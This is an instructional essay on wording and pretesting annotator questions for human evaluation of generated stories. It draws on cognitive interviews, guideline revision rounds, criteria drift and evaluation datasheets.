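With the new wording, eight people changed their answer about Joke 1, all from yes to no. That is well above two, and their reasons show that they had been judging whether it was a proper pun. Most of the disagreement about Joke 1 therefore came from the old question. For Joke 2, three people changed their answer, and the amount of disagreement hardly changed. The people who said yes had laughed, and those who said no wrote things like "puns leave me cold". This disagreement reflects a difference in taste, and the researchers should report it.

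Joke 3 is the most instructive case because the better question produced more disagreement. Nearly everyone had agreed that the joke was competent, but it amused only half of them. Researchers who chose between the two wordings by agreement alone would have kept the worse question.

Agreement can also rise because the new question measures something else, as it would if "Is this joke funny?" were replaced with "Does this joke contain a pun?". Researchers therefore need to check the reasons people give for their answers both before and after the rewording, to see whether they match the intended reading.

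Asking the same question twice is the weakest way to detect a misreading, since someone who misunderstands "funny" in the same way both times will look consistent. But it can identify careless annotators without removing those who merely hold an unusual opinion, so Amidei and colleagues and Fleisig and colleagues both recommend checking whether annotators agree with themselves.

Annotators can be wrong about the reasons for their answers, but the reasons they give can still reveal problems other than misread questions and differences in taste, such as missing background knowledge. An annotator who writes "I don't know what a Time Lord is" has understood the question about comprehensibility and answered it honestly. Rewording the question won't change that answer, but explaining the term might.

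## Drafting a question and testing it before the study

Researchers can collect reasons and try out a second wording before the main study, while the question is still easy to change. Hämäläinen and Alnajjar recommend this under the heading "Run some tests". They prefer testing in person because it gives more direct feedback than crowdsourcing. None of the 23 papers they surveyed discussed testing its questions. Survey researchers call such a trial a pretest. Even questions that look clear on paper need one, including the repaired version of the pun question.

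### Asking people what a question means

In a conventional pretest, interviewers try the questionnaire on a few people and watch for problems. Presser, Couper and colleagues (2004), in *Methods for Testing and Evaluating Survey Questions*, point out that people can misunderstand a question without showing any sign of it. A cognitive interview is meant to expose these misunderstandings. The interviewer asks people to think aloud as they answer, to restate the question in their own words, or to answer follow-up questions called probes. For "Is this story coherent?", a probe might be "What does 'coherent' mean to you here?" or "What would a story need for you to give it a 5?" In *Please speak in Hindi*, a study of digital access in North India, interviewers asked each question exactly as written and got an answer before they probed, so the probes couldn't influence that answer.

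In *The Serendiptionnaire*, Binst and Smets (2026) developed a questionnaire about serendipity, the experience of coming across something good by chance, through three rounds of nine cognitive interviews. People browsed a platform such as Instagram or YouTube, then thought aloud while they answered questions about what they had seen. After each round, the researchers rewrote the questions that people had misread. Some people didn't know the word "novel", and others took "new" to mean "unusual", so the final version asks about things they "had not seen before". Different people took "past" to mean their own lives, history, or content they had already watched. One woman thought content "outside my typical preferences" meant content she would rather not see.

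Many people ignored the introduction to the questionnaire, even with a researcher sitting next to them. If annotators need information to understand a question, it should probably go in the question itself. Binst and Smets also changed some items after the last round of testing, including one about nostalgia, so they didn't test the final wording of those items.

Researchers typically conduct between 5 and 15 cognitive interviews per round, according to *Cognitive Interviews Best Practices* (2007), a guide from the University of Michigan. *Quality of explanation of xAI from the prespective of Italian end-users* (2025) describes a pretest with five students that led to only minor changes. The small number of changes is weak evidence that the questions were clear, because five interviews miss many problems.

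Blair and Conrad (2011), in *Sample Size for Cognitive Interview Pretesting*, measured how many problems pretests of different sizes find. They took 60 questions from established surveys and deliberately damaged each one. Ten interviewers who didn't know about the damage conducted 90 cognitive interviews, which revealed 210 different problems. They then drew random samples of the interviews to simulate smaller pretests. On average, five interviews revealed 22% of the problems, 20 revealed half, and 50 revealed about 80%. Small samples did better on the problems that experts considered most harmful, but they still missed some of those.

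Ordinary questionnaires contain fewer flaws than these did, but each flaw can be just as hard to find. Blair and Conrad give a formula for the chance that a pretest reveals a particular problem:

chance = 1 − (1 − *dp*)^*n*

where *p* is the share of people who have the problem, *d* is the chance of noticing it when it occurs, and *n* is the number of interviews. Suppose one person in five thinks "coherent" means "grammatical", and the interviewer notices this half the time. Then *dp* is 0.1, and five interviews have a 41% chance of revealing the misreading, while 20 have an 88% chance. The number of questions doesn't appear in the formula. A questionnaire with three questions therefore needs as many interviews as one with 60, although each interview will be much shorter.

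Cognitive interviews can also mislead. Presser and colleagues describe an experiment in which three organisations each conducted ten interviews about the same questionnaire, and the problems they reported overlapped only modestly. In another study, probes that asked people to elaborate caused difficulties that people wouldn't otherwise have had. A few interviews are therefore better at showing that a misreading is possible than at showing how common it is. To prove that a new wording is better, researchers need to compare it with the old one in an experiment. Still, there is some evidence that pretests identify real problems. In a test of an 83-item questionnaire, the questions that interviews and expert reviews had flagged caused more trouble in the actual survey.

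### Revising guidelines in rounds

Another way to find misreadings is to have several annotators rate the same texts and discuss where they differed. Godwin and Piwek (2016), in *Collecting Reliable Human Judgements on Machine-Generated Language*, did this with the results of a 2010 contest for programs that turn a sentence into questions about it. The contest's judges had rated the questions on five criteria but agreed poorly. Every score had a label, such as "The question relates mostly to the input sentence", but the guidelines explained little else. Godwin and Piwek kept the labels and set out to improve the guidelines.

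The judges refined the guidelines in rounds. In each round, they read the guidelines and independently rated about 40 questions generated from nine newspaper sentences that weren't part of the contest. Wherever their scores differed by more than one point, they discussed how they had reached them, tried to agree on a general rule, and added it to the guidelines. They found 48 such differences in the first round, 17 in the second and three in the third, then stopped and independently rated the questions from the contest.

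| Krippendorff's alpha | Original judges | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance to the sentence | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| Question type | 0.32 | 0.86 |
| Grammar and fluency | 0.41 | 0.84 |
| Ambiguity | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| Variety | 0.35 | 0.90 |

Some corrections were very basic, such as a note added after the first round that 1 was the best score, not the worst. A judge who reverses the scale will disagree with everyone else even if they all understand "relevance" the same way. Mistakes like this might explain why the original judges agreed so little about question type, even though they only had to check whether a program had produced the kind of question requested, such as a "who" or "where" question.

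Godwin and Piwek treat the new figures as an upper limit because the judges had written the guidelines they applied. The judges may have learned things from one another that they never wrote down, and new judges would have only the written guidelines. Piwek's later study with Amidei and Willis is a reason for caution, since clarifying the guidelines there didn't produce high agreement.

The judges may also have changed what they were measuring. Under the new guidelines, they could test for ambiguity by asking whether more information from the sentence would make the question more specific. But "When did Napoleon die?" isn't ambiguous, even though adding "on Saint Helena" would make it more specific. Godwin and Piwek wanted to know what ordinary English speakers would think of the questions, but people who have spent three rounds developing shared rules may no longer judge as ordinary speakers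 do.

### From "Is this story coherent?" to three questions

Hämäläinen and Alnajjar list several things that "coherent" might mean to an annotator. They ask whether a text is coherent if it repeats the same words, and whether grammar counts. They also ask whether a complex figure of speech can seem coherent to someone with only a few seconds to think about it, and whether a story seems more coherent if it fits the reader's beliefs. This invented story could prompt all of these readings:

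> Mara hated boats. One evening she threw the only key to her shop into the harbour, which was a closed mouth. The next morning she unlock the shop as usual. A fortune-teller came in and foretold snow, and by noon it was snowing. Mara bought a boat and sailed away singing.

If researchers ask "Is this story coherent?", one annotator might give it a 4 because Mara, the shop and the boats keep coming up. Another might give it a 2 because of the word "unlock". A third might think "a closed mouth" is nonsense, while a slower reader would see an image of a harbour from which the key can't be recovered. A fourth might object that nobody can tell fortunes. All four could miss that Mara opens her shop with a key she has thrown away.

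A second draft is **"Do the events in this story fit together?"** Because it asks about events, annotators have less reason to consider grammar, repeated words or figures of speech. But it no longer measures how well the sentences connect, which many people would consider part of coherence, so a story with a sensible plot and a confusing style could score well.

Suppose the researchers show this draft to some people and ask them to restate it. One says it means "Could this really happen?", so the fortune-teller is still a problem. A third draft, **"Within the world of the story, do the events fit together?"**, avoids that reading but no longer measures plausibility. A story about a surgeon who mends broken legs by singing would pass, as long as she did so throughout.

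People now restate the question in three ways. Some look for contradictions, some ask whether Mara behaves like the same person throughout, and others ask whether one event leads to another. These are all reasonable interpretations of "fit together", so the fourth draft asks about them separately:

1. Do any events in the story contradict each other?
2. Does any character change without explanation?
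3. Does each event follow from earlier ones?

Annotators no longer have to choose between the three meanings or weigh them, but the researchers lose information about how well the story holds together overall and whether it has a consistent theme. Each question still applies to the whole story. This matters because annotators can't judge coherence from a text broken into separate facts, as Elangovan, Liu and colleagues (2024) warn in *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework*.

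A further trial exposes more misreadings. Someone counts a character's lie as a contradiction. Someone else counts a new haircut as an unexplained change. Several people think "follow from" means "come after", so they answer yes for every story. The fifth draft tries to prevent this:

1. Apart from characters' lies and mistakes, does anything in the story contradict something else in it? If so, what?
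2. Do a character's attitudes or aims change in a way the story never explains? If so, whose?
3. After the opening, does anything important happen that nothing earlier in the story led up to? If so, what?

As with the pun, annotators have to write down what they found. But the new wording has drawbacks. The second question no longer covers changes in appearance, though the first will catch some of them, such as eyes that turn from blue to brown. The third leaves out small gaps in the plot and can count a deliberate surprise as a fault. Mara buying a boat could count under both the second and third questions, so adding up the answers would penalise the story twice for one problem.

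Hurried annotators would still need more time to understand "a closed mouth", however the questions are worded. Researchers would have to let them reread the story, and could use the interviews to see how long they need. Because the three questions cover less than "coherence" does, researchers should also report the results as the share of stories with contradictions or unexplained changes.

Losses like these are common when researchers try to improve agreement. Harvey and colleagues interviewed a researcher who had annotated trial transcripts for stereotypes of women. Her team judged longer stretches of text to make agreement easier, but then couldn't count how often a stereotype was repeated. Dropping a difficult question is easier than rewriting it, but the questionnaire may then miss part of what it was meant to cover. *EmpathiSEr* (2025), a questionnaire about empathy in software engineering,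 removed statements after most interviewees found them hard to interpret or relate to.

### Answers, examples and reasons

The answer options also need testing. With only yes and no, annotators have to decide whether a tiny slip counts as a contradiction. Researchers could offer "no", "yes, but it hardly matters" and "yes, and it spoils the story". These labels are still open to interpretation, as "mostly" and "slightly" were for the judges in the 2010 contest. *CEI* (2026), a test of how well language models understand implied meaning, gave its annotators an example for each point on its scales of emotion.

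Examples are most useful for doubtful cases. Elangovan and colleagues discuss the question "Is there a dog in this image?", which seems clear but is hard to answer when the image shows a wolf, a toy dog or half a dog. They describe a procedure in which annotators first pick out images that they find ambiguous. The researchers then label a few of these and add them to the instructions for the real task. The examples therefore include cases that annotators found difficult, not only those the researchers imagined.

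Examples can also narrow what annotators look for. If the only example of a contradiction involves a lost key, annotators may look for missing objects and overlook a character who dies twice. It should help to show several kinds of contradiction and to take the examples from stories that none of the systems under test produced. But a long list can be counterproductive, since Elangovan and colleagues warn that people work slowly or inconsistently when guidelines are too detailed to remember.

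A "don't know" option can show that a question is too hard, as it did for some of the statements about Finnish poems. Two separate options, "The story doesn't give enough information" and "I couldn't follow the story", would be more informative. The guidelines for *CEI* similarly distinguish how hard a text is to interpret from how sure the annotator feels.

An open question about reasons is especially useful in a pilot, a small trial run of the whole study. The annotators for *CEI* wrote two to four sentences about each text, including other interpretations they had considered. These explanations could expose an ambiguity even where everyone chose the same answer. But the annotators handled 60 texts in about an hour, so if they wrote their explanations in the same session, they had only about a minute per text and little time to consider alternatives. Researchers could ask for full reasons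 on a few pilot stories and, in the main study, ask annotators only to name the fault.

### When reading changes the criteria

Testing the wording is enough only if researchers already know what they want to measure. Shankar and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, found that people often work this out as they read the model's answers. In their study, a model had picked out well-known names from tweets. Nine people who build software with language models thought aloud as they marked its answers good or bad and chose criteria for an automatic checker.

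Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of mistakes, and the same five also reinterpreted their existing criteria. Two began by rejecting any answer that included something other than a proper noun. After reading more answers, they wanted to require only that most of the items be proper nouns. Shankar and colleagues call this "criteria drift" and say that people need criteria to grade outputs but discover their criteria by grading.

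Researchers who write three questions about coherence and then leave them unchanged can run into two problems. A system might produce a fault they didn't expect, such as a narrator who is "she" in one paragraph and "I" in the next. Annotators' standards may also shift during the study, so that a contradiction that seemed serious in the first story seems minor in the fortieth. One researcher told Harvey and colleagues that, as people annotate data, "your understanding of the construct will change".

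Rewriting the questions halfway through is risky too. The relaxed rule about proper nouns allowed more of what the model already did, and researchers could unintentionally change their definition of coherence to suit their own system. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) raises a related doubt about whether people's criteria really change or they are just reacting to the particular outputs they have seen.

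A pilot on separate texts lets much of this happen before it can affect the results. Researchers can generate extra stories with every system they plan to compare, read them, and revise the questions. They can then finalize the wording and leave those stories out of the study. One participant in Shankar and colleagues' study thought everyone should look at 20 or more examples before choosing criteria. Annotators can also practise on the pilot stories, which gives their standards some time to settle.

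But a pilot can miss rare faults. If a fault occurs in 2% of stories, a pilot of 50 stories has a 36% chance of not containing it. Shankar and colleagues also doubt that criteria ever settle completely, because people adapt them to the outputs they see. Their study is limited evidence for this, since participants had at most 40 minutes and chose their own criteria, whereas annotators usually apply someone else's.

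Researchers can reduce the effect of any remaining drift in annotators' standards by showing the systems' stories in random order, so that a change affects all the systems about equally. They can also repeat a few early stories near the end to see whether annotators' answers have changed. If a new fault turns up during the study, researchers can add a question about it and have annotators go back over all the stories, but they should report that they added the question later.

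### Recording the wording

Few published papers print the questions that annotators answered, and a datasheet gives researchers a place to record them. Belz and Thomson (2024), in *HEDS 3.0*, present the third version of the Human Evaluation Datasheet. Among other things, researchers have to copy in the exact question and any definition that annotators saw. For the question about contradictions, some of the entries might be:

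| What the datasheet asks for | Entry |
|---|---|
| Name of the quality, as shown to annotators | No name given |
| Definition, as shown to annotators | No definition given |
| Exact question | "Apart from characters' lies and mistakes, does anything in the story contradict something else in it? If so, what?" |
| Possible answers | No / Yes, but it hardly matters / Yes, and it spoils the story / I couldn't follow the story |
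| Training | Two practice stories with the answers explained |

Researchers also have to match their criterion to a standard name, such as one from the QCET taxonomy. Belz and Thomson tell them to give the most weight to the exact question and the least to the name that annotators saw. If a form is headed "Coherence" but asks only about contradictions, researchers should classify the criterion by the question.

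Ideally, researchers complete the datasheet once the design is final but before the study begins, and register it publicly. If they later change the wording, readers can compare the two versions. Publishing the rejected drafts and how people interpreted them would also help other teams avoid known ambiguities, such as "follow from", which can mean "come after".
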